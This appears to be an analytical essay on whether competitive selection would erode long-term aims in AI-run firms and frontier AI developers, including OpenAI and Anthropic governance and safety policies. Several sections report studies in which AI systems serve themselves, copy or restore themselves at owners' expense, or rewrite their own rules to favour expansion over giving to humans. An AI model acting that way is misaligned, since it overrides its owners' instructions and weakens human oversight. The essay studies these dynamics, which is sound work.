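Some governments now describe AI as a shared danger, as Shulman expected. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and disclosure of risks. Qiushi, the theory journal of China's Communist Party, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026), which warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

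Neither the proposal nor the essay makes any country slow down. By 4 December, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). A government without that power will find it hard to promise a rival country that its companies will stop.

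## Judging whether AI-run firms would intensify selection

Banks, companies and governments are slow to train staff and almost impossible to copy, which may be why the evidence for selection among them is weak. A firm run by AI could add a thousand trained workers in an afternoon and give them all the same instructions. Distinguishing the effects of competition on a population of firms from the changes firms make to themselves helps to judge whether this would favour short-sighted owners.

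The population geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that makes this separation. For firms, it is

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E[*w* × (*z*′ − *z*)]

Here *z* measures a trait of a firm, such as the fraction of its resources that serves long-run instructions, and *z*′ is the same measure one period later, in the firm or its successors. *w* is the firm's growth relative to the average. Averages (E and *z̄*) weight each firm by its resources.

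The change in a trait's average equals the trait's covariance with growth, which biologists call selection, plus the average change in the trait as firms pass it on, which they call transmission. *Price's equation made clear* explains that transmission covers every change that doesn't come from some members growing faster than others. For firms, it therefore includes adaptation.

Suppose the two exercise-app firms start with equal resources, and in one year the quarterly firm grows by 10% and the wellbeing firm by 6%. Selection lowers the share of resources that serves long-run wellbeing from 50% to 49.1%. If the wellbeing firm's directors also switch a tenth of its resources to quarterly targets, transmission lowers the share by another 4.9 points, which is more than five years of selection would at these growth rates.

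Because *w* is relative growth, a trait that helps every firm equally doesn't spread. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* gives the example of a gene that saves a whole species from extinction. The gene doesn't become more common, because the animals without it benefit just as much. Likewise, safety research that protects a whole industry doesn't help the firm that does it grow faster than its competitors.

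### Why companies evolve slowly

Productivity gaps between companies in the same industry are large and persistent, yet the best companies don't multiply until their copies dominate the economy. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the writer Gwern Branwen attributes this to companies' inability to replicate, even though they vary and competition selects among them. A bacterium divides into cells that are hard to tell apart, but when a large corporation sets up a new one, the new company may have none of what made its parent successful, because companies consist of people. Gwern thinks that, apart from new technology, the average corporation is little more efficient than one of fifty years ago.

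Bankruptcy also gives owners very little information. When a company fails after making millions of decisions, nobody can tell whether the cause was the accountant, the research budget or a war abroad. Gwern describes markets as a slow but hard-to-fool check on the planning inside firms, which is faster but may be pursuing the wrong target.

Poor copying limits how much selection can build up. Suppose competition shifts a trait by one unit in each generation of companies, and each new company keeps half of whatever set its parent apart from the average. The total shift then never exceeds two units, however long competition continues. If new companies keep 99% of the difference, the limit is a hundred units. Yudkowsky points out that DNA copies itself with about one error per hundred million bases, and that a gene with a 3% advantage still takes 768 generations to spread, whereas companies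 have had ten generations at most.

### Copying staff, teams and whole firms

AI could make companies much easier to copy. *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), by Dwarkesh Patel with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, imagines companies in which AI does all the work and all the management. Such a company could copy its best engineer's skills and judgement, a team that works well together, and eventually a whole successful organisation. For example, copies of Google's chief executive could replace its 30,000 middle managers, with a central AI absorbing what they all learn. Patel expects competition to select among these firms faster than ever before, but he is only 25% sure that the description is roughly right.

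Exact copying would make an owner's goals last longer. A human company can lose its founder's aim as it hires people who joined for other reasons. A company that keeps 98% of the aim each year has 90% of it left after five years but 36% after fifty. Exact copying therefore helps owners with distant aims more than owners who want results this quarter. But if the owner changes the instruction, the new one can reach every branch the same day.

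Exact copying can also weaken selection by removing variety. Yudkowsky discusses a proposal to encrypt the instructions of self-copying machines so that any error would scramble them completely. The machines could multiply for a long time but would hardly evolve, because they would all be alike. Similarly, if one company fills an industry with identical branches, competition between them can't change their aims.

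Identical copies can also fail together. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, describe a population of AI copies that must choose between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct. Only the copies that chose the task leave successors in 80% of generations, and only those that followed the rule do in the other 20%. If every copy always chooses the task, the population has an 11% chance of lasting ten generations. The population grows fastest in the long run when 20% of the copies follow the rule. A company with a thousand branches that all use the same sales trick runs a milder version of this risk, since one new law could hurt them all at once.

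Selection could also happen inside a single firm. Patel wonders whether an AI-run firm would give more money and computing power to the departments that perform best. This could change the firm every week without any bankruptcy. If the firm judges departments by measures that give quick results, goals that are easy to measure would receive more of its resources, even if its owner has plans for the next century.

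### More growth in less time

Today a profitable company often can't grow faster than it can hire and train people. Suppose the quarterly app firm earns 40% a year on its capital and the wellbeing firm earns 30%, but hiring limits both to 20% growth, so neither gains on the other. If AI removes that limit and both firms reinvest all their earnings as they come in, their growth rates differ by 10 percentage points, and the wellbeing firm's size relative to its rival's halves about every seven years. Faster scaling therefore strengthens selection for more profitable firms, whether or not their owners are short-sighted.

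Faster economy-wide growth can also make an existing disadvantage compound faster. In Christiano's savings example, someone who saves 95% of income in an economy that saves 99% loses about 9% of their share each time the economy grows tenfold. Tenfold growth takes 23 years at a continuous rate of 10% a year, and 2.3 years at 100%.

If a parliament takes four years to notice a problem and pass a tax, the damage by then depends heavily on the growth rate. The last column covers a principal at a larger disadvantage, whose wealth grows at three quarters of the economy's rate.

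| Economy's growth rate | Time to grow tenfold | Share lost in four years by the 95% saver | Share lost in four years at three quarters of the economy's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 77 years | 0.5% | 3% |
| 10% | 23 years | 1.6% | 10% |
| 100% | 2.3 years | 15% | 63% |

This applies only to disadvantages that grow in proportion to income. In the models based on Ramsey's work, the gap between patient and impatient owners would not compound any sooner.

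Governments could also use AI to respond faster, though they may adopt it later than firms do. *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a future in which many slow adopters of AI go out of business in the 2030s, while most regulators stay behind the firms they regulate. In the story, the public doesn't want to hand legislation to machines, and firms lobby against new rules. Only Estonia keeps up, using automated regulators. The story isn't evidence, but the law's response time does matter as much as the firms' growth.

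### When rivals copy each other's methods

Which firms grow faster currently depends on large differences in skill as well as on their owners' goals. Suppose an unusual goal lowers a firm's growth by 1 percentage point a year, while differences in skill give firms' growth rates a standard deviation of 10 points. The firm still has a 47% chance of growing faster than a randomly chosen rival without the goal. If every firm copies the best methods and the standard deviation falls to 1 point, that chance drops to 24%.

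The goal costs 1 point in both cases, so its expected effect in the Price equation is the same. But skill and luck no longer hide that cost, so selection on goals becomes more reliable.

*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) models investors who all want their wealth to grow as fast as possible but learn in different ways. Selection on skill can be harsh while their methods differ. An investor survives only if the total growth they lose through mistakes stays within a fixed amount of every rival's, so some whose average loss per period shrinks to zero still end up with none of the market. If the investors could copy the best learner straight away, the model would have no selection among them. It can't show which goals survive, because all its investors have the same goal.

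The advantage a firm gains from a better method depends on how long rivals take to copy it. A method that adds 20 percentage points to annual growth puts its inventor about 10% ahead if rivals copy it after six months, but makes the inventor 2.7 times their size if they take five years.

Private data could keep firms slow to copy one another. Patel notes that General Motors can hire Tesla's engineers, but it can't get Tesla's self-driving model or the millions of hours of driving behind it without stealing them. He expects this kind of knowledge to become more valuable once skilled labour is trivial to copy. Differences in data would then again hide the disadvantage of having an unusual goal. They would also make an early lead harder to overturn, so patient owners as well as short-sighted ones would have a reason to sign up customers quickly.

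Imitators may also copy more than they intend. A far-sighted firm that follows the deferral argument needs to copy its rival's methods without the rival's goals, which is easy if the two are separate. But if the rival's success comes from a long set of instructions that nobody fully understands, the imitator may copy the whole set, including whatever makes the AI neglect customers.

### Fewer and larger firms

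The economist Ronald Coase argued that companies exist because coordinating work inside them can be cheaper than buying everything on the market. AI could make internal coordination far cheaper, so Patel expects companies to grow much larger. He doesn't think one company must take over the economy, because a firm that gets too big can lose touch with what customers want.

With only a few large firms, selection would have little effect, as with the great powers. The owner of a dominant firm could spend its profits on malaria research or on yachts without much fear of a rival. How the firm used its power would then depend mostly on who owned it when competition weakened, and on whether that person had gained control by being short-sighted.

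In *Looking back from 2041*, regulators break up monopolies more readily than before, because an AI-run company loses less efficiency when it is split. This would restore the number of competitors. But if each part kept the same instructions, they would all have the same goals, and competition could not favour some goals over others until the new owners changed those instructions.

### Staff who don't need bonuses

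The channels discussed so far mostly speed up or slow down competition. AI's obedience could help owners whose goals are hard to measure, because some of their current disadvantage comes from having to motivate people.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explained in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output. Many jobs combine tasks that are easy to measure with tasks that aren't. Strong rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the others, so an employer who values both kinds may do better with a flat salary.

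Suppose the wellbeing firm wants its coach to spend half her time on renewing subscriptions and half on careful advice. If the firm pays her $50 for each renewal, she will spend little time on advice. A flat salary lets her divide her time properly but gives her less reason to work hard, and she might get 20% less done. The quarterly firm can pay the bonus without this problem because renewals are all it wants. An AI coach that obeys its owner will divide its effort as instructed without a bonus, so the quarterly firm loses that advantage. The 20% is illustrative, and the real figure probably varies a lot between jobs.

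Pressure from investors would remain, however. Patel expects the knowledge gap between managers and shareholders to widen, because AI managers will know everything about the company while shareholders know as little as they do now. If the board needs a high share price, an obedient AI will help it inflate this quarter's earnings, as managers do in Stein's model.

### Models in which the AI has its own aims

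Several recent models that seem to test the claim assume that some AI serves itself. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) studies profit-maximising firms that use AI to make and promote more AI. Machines that distort production in favour of machines can then displace efficient ones. Unless the AI is perfectly transparent, the only stable outcome in the model reduces human consumption to what Ely and Szentes call catastrophic levels.

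In Lo and Zhao (2026), *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, some AI systems help humans while others use all their resources to copy themselves. Helping slows an AI's growth, but people may choose to restore the helpful systems first after a shared failure. Selection can then favour some helpfulness, unless people often restore the wrong systems or AI learns to restore itself. The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) predicts that selection will also act on corporations run by AI. If the AI systems in one corporation pursue conflicting goals, they use up its assets until it can't buy computing power, so corporations with more coherent goals survive.

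An obedient AI would not copy itself at its owner's expense, so these results don't show that owners' goals would drift. The results may still suggest what could protect a wellbeing firm. Its customers might help it through a crisis because it had treated them well, if they could tell it apart from firms that only appeared to treat customers well.

### Selection on written instructions

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which selection occurred without any AI pursuing its own aims. Twenty agents, all copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 that differed only in their written instructions, answered an arithmetic question in each of 25 rounds. When an agent ran out of money, a new one replaced it, with a reworded copy of a successful agent's instructions. The agents had no information about how the market paid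 and got no feedback.

One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. Another paid 100 units for any answer, right or wrong, and charged 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) that the agent wrote. Accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because agents that showed less working got more answers wrong. An agent that wrote 309 tokens a round, the average at the start, would use up its initial 1,000 units in its fifth round. At 160 tokens, the average at the end, it would last until its seventeenth. Some of the surviving instructions included the words "no reasoning, no steps shown, no explanation".

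In eight of ten runs of the market that charged for tokens, all the final agents descended from a single original agent. In a third set of runs, Pilgrim and colleagues removed agents at random, and accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, though that rise could be chance. If the rewording caused it, rewording was also pushing accuracy up in the token market, and selection was strong enough to reverse that effect.

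The result fits the claim that measurable goals can crowd out other goals, because nobody asked for wrong answers. But the market paid for wrong answers as readily as right ones, whereas a customer who checked them would have stopped buying. The experiment also didn't vary anyone's time horizon.

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) comes closer to the choice between spending and growth. In the paper, a hundred AI-run farms follow short written constitutions. Hops farms and barley farms must trade to make beer. Each farm then decides how much of its beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Forty farms close each round, and the farms that invested most are most likely to take over the vacant places, where they install their own constitutions. The AI also revises each farm's constitution after every round.

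When every farm started with a rule to give humans at least half its beer, humans received only 14% of the beer over a hundred rounds. Selection alone could cause a fast decline in this setting. If one hops farm and one barley farm gave humans nothing while the other 98 gave half, constitutions like those of the first two would spread to half of all farms in about thirteen rounds on average, even if nobody revised a constitution.

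Chassang then tried rules that made farms refuse to trade with others that didn't share.

| Starting constitution | Humans' share of the beer | Beer to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Share at least half | 14% | 2,371 |
| Also refuse farms that won't share | 22% | 3,412 |
| Also refuse farms without such trading rules | 27% | 3,472 |
| Share less with selfish partners, and relax the trading rules when sharing is rare | 33% | 4,334 |

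The strictest rules increased humans' share but hardly increased the amount of beer they received, because farms turned down so many trades. Sharing declined over time under every constitution.

In a simplified version of the model, Chassang proved that strict enforcers nearly disappear in the long run if there are many farms and mutations are rare. With ten farms and half the beer going to humans, they would hold about 0.2% of the farms. Flexible enforcers defer sharing, investing everything in expansion while they are in a minority and sharing only once it is safe. Under certain conditions, they make up the whole population at least half the time.

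The farms compete on accumulation, and none is more short-sighted than another. Part of the decline comes from the AI rewriting its own rules to promote growth. Humans have no control after the start in Chassang's model, whereas a real owner could tell an obedient AI never to revise a sharing rule. That owner would still lose ground to farms that shared less. Refusing to trade works only while production is spread among many farms, so it would fail if AI concentrated production in a few giant firms.

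### Adaptation gains more speed than selection

AI could speed up adaptation much more than it speeds up selection. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three ways for a population of AI agents to recover after its environment changes. At the start, only one agent in 10,000 behaves in the best way for the new conditions. Selection alone takes about 145 generations to remove 99% of the shortfall in growth caused by outdated behaviour. Recovery takes 22 generations if the other agents learn and pass on what they learn, and about 6 if they also try out a new variant of themselves in each generation.

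The agents move toward a wrong target as fast as toward the right one, and selection corrects them slowly. Suppose the best behaviour is to choose an action 60% of the time, and the agents aim for 55%. By Lo and Zhao's formula, the ratio of these agents to agents with the best behaviour would halve about every 136 generations. A generation here is one cycle of improving an AI system, and the length of a cycle isn't part of the model.

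If AI-run firms behave similarly, a firm that lets its AI revise plans according to quarterly profit could become as short-sighted as its rivals within a few revisions, long before competition drove any firm out of business. The owner can prevent this by telling the AI to keep the long-run aim. Selection would then act on any growth the firm gives up by following that instruction.

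## Testing the claim on AI developers

The companies that build advanced AI already state long-term goals that are hard to measure. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 with a similar purpose. Both companies need enormous sums for computing power and compete hard for customers. Competition might weaken their goals by changing who controls the companies, taking business from those that turn customers away, or leading them to weaken their safety promises.

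### OpenAI's nonprofit and its investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm to raise money and capped investors' returns, with any excess going to the nonprofit. Microsoft then invested more than $13 billion and reportedly claimed about 49% of the profits, according to The Decoder. OpenAI later planned to separate the business fully from the nonprofit but dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It chose instead to keep the nonprofit in control and turn the business into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose alongside profit.

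OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft received 27% of the company, worth about $135 billion, and that the deal lifted long-standing limits on raising capital. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor (2025), valued the nonprofit's stake at about $130 billion, which works out at 26%. The nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model.

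OpenAI restructured partly to "raise the capital required to accomplish our mission", as Taylor wrote in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*. This is adaptation, because the same nonprofit changed its terms to attract investors. It exchanged its claim on all profits above the cap for about a quarter of the shares, and kept its formal control. How independently it will use that control is harder to judge, since its directors also sit on the company's board.

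There may have been some selection among OpenAI's staff. The Decoder reports that leading researchers, including Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left after warning that the company was putting growth ahead of safety. If the people who care most about a distant goal keep leaving, a company's aims can shift even if no one who stays changes their mind.

### Anthropic's votes and its bills

Anthropic raised even more money while giving outside investors less say. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the board had seven seats before the company filed to go public in October 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust filled four, ordinary shareholders two, and investors with a special class of shares one.

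Under the structure in the filing, the trust still elects most of the board. The seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on almost everything else, including the election of the remaining directors, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Based on the share counts in the article, the founders own roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would not reduce the votes they hold through the joint share.

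| | OpenAI since October 2025 | Anthropic under its October 2026 filing |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses most directors | The nonprofit | The Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| That body's financial stake | About 26% | None |
| Large corporate partners | Microsoft owns 27% | Amazon and Google hold shares that normally carry no vote |
| Votes for public shareholders | No public sale of shares | At most 49.9% |

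So Anthropic's need for capital did not give its investors control, and this check shows neither selection nor adaptation there. Investors seem willing to accept such terms from companies they badly want to own. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, up from about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Shares in technology companies with several classes also beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. But companies with excellent prospects can more easily insist on founder control, so that control may not be why they succeeded.

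The founders can lose control. Their voting share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, and if no majority of them agrees on how to use it, it follows the public's votes. The trust may also be weaker than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, and thinks it looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety.

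Founders with voting control also have to pay for computing power. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the rate of its latest quarter, and at the end of September it had $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Founders who slowed down for safety would still have to meet or renegotiate those commitments. Shareholders can't remove them for slowing down, but a shortage of revenue could force them to speed up again.

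### Refusing the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to help it use AI for national security, Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. Anthropic's contract was worth $200 million, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The two sides later disputed its terms. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon insisted on access for all lawful purposes.

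In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026). The Pentagon also designated the company a *supply-chain risk*, which restricts the use of Claude by the military and defence contractors. It did so under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court.

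Two courts reached different conclusions. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The Pentagon could stop buying Claude, but it could not use the dispute to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with the company (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as that kind of risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to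 rehear the case.

Meanwhile the work went to competitors. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved off Anthropic's models. Users of Maven, a military system supplied by the software company Palantir, had switched to OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael said they liked ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said the change had not affected operations. Both men had reason to play down the loss of Claude.

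This is selection over one customer's budget. Anthropic kept its terms, and the Pentagon moved its money to suppliers it found more acceptable. But this differed from ordinary competition because the Pentagon could also use the powers of government against a supplier that refused. A supermarket that dislikes a farmer's terms can buy its eggs elsewhere, but it can't invoke national security to tell its other suppliers to stop using the farmer's eggs in what they sell it.

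The dispute is also weak evidence about time horizons. A company can object to mass surveillance because of what it would do to people this year, and a company with that objection would have lost the contract whether it planned for the short or long term.

### What the refusal cost

The whole $200 million contract was worth little more than one day of Anthropic's revenue, which was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million in the same quarter.

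The full cost was probably higher, since the president's order covered every federal agency and the designation affects contractors too. Anthropic also told investors that the dispute might lead customers to delay or abandon purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts. Companies usually warn investors about even unlikely risks, so the warning doesn't show that many customers have left.

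Anthropic's total revenue shows no sign of a large loss of sales from the Pentagon dispute. Sales were about twelve times as high as a year earlier. Growth did slow from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and the company went from an operating profit to a loss of $567 million. But the dispute is an unlikely cause, because the government acted in February, before the very fast growth of the second quarter. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Mowshowitz attributes the slower growth largely to a strong model from OpenAI and to customers' dislike of some of Anthropic's models.

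But rapid growth can hide a disadvantage. Suppose that without the dispute Anthropic would have grown by 50% a quarter instead of 47%. Nobody could find that difference in its accounts, yet it would leave the company 8% smaller after a year than it would otherwise have been, and about a third smaller after five years. Selection also depends on growth relative to rivals. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic did worse than OpenAI in the third quarter, even though Anthropic's revenue rose by nearly half.

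### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Competitive pressure shows most clearly in the policies that developers publish about AI models' dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. These policies set out which safeguards a model needs before the developer trains it further or releases it.

The three best-known policies all now make some safeguards depend on what other companies do. Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025 and said that some measures help society only if every relevant developer takes them, so it might adopt them only if others did. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to let it relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly.

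In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 commitment to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Its revised policy also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

Anthropic took a similar line with investors, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its filing. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it won't act alone to slow the progress of the most advanced models. In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, the rest "needs to be across the industry or it's no good". He also reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses its AI to help build better AI.

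These revisions are adaptation, since the same companies rewrote their own rules and gave competitors as the reason. They don't show that the companies became short-sighted. If a rival will build the same dangerous system a month later, a developer that pauses alone loses a great deal and prevents very little harm, so even someone who cared only about the year 2100 might drop the promise. The same argument also suits a company that wants to keep selling, and we can't tell from a published explanation which motive mattered more. We could learn more from whether each company supports laws that bind all of them, including laws that would make it lose a lead.

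Conditional promises can also spread one company's carelessness. Suppose four developers will each relax a safeguard once any rival has done so. If one careless developer relaxes it, the other three will follow, although they would rather have kept it. If each waited until two rivals had relaxed the safeguard, the other three would keep it. OpenAI's promise to check the danger first works a little like waiting for a second rival, because it gives the others time to object.

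### Evidence from a boom

We can't learn much about selection from a handful of companies over a few years. Their growth depends heavily on which of them has the best model at the time, and one good model can outweigh years of small losses from restraint. Investors have also been unusually generous. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it when it filed, according to Mowshowitz. It could therefore afford to lose a customer on principle, whereas a developer three months from running out of money might have signed.

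Restraint may also win customers. A bank might prefer a supplier that turned down the Pentagon, expecting it to be strict with the bank's own data too. If so, Anthropic's revenue includes a gain from its reputation that partly offsets what the refusal cost, and a reader of its accounts can't separate the two.

But customers mostly pay for safety they can check. A hospital can test whether a model leaks patients' records, but not whether the developer's research has made a catastrophe in 2040 less likely.
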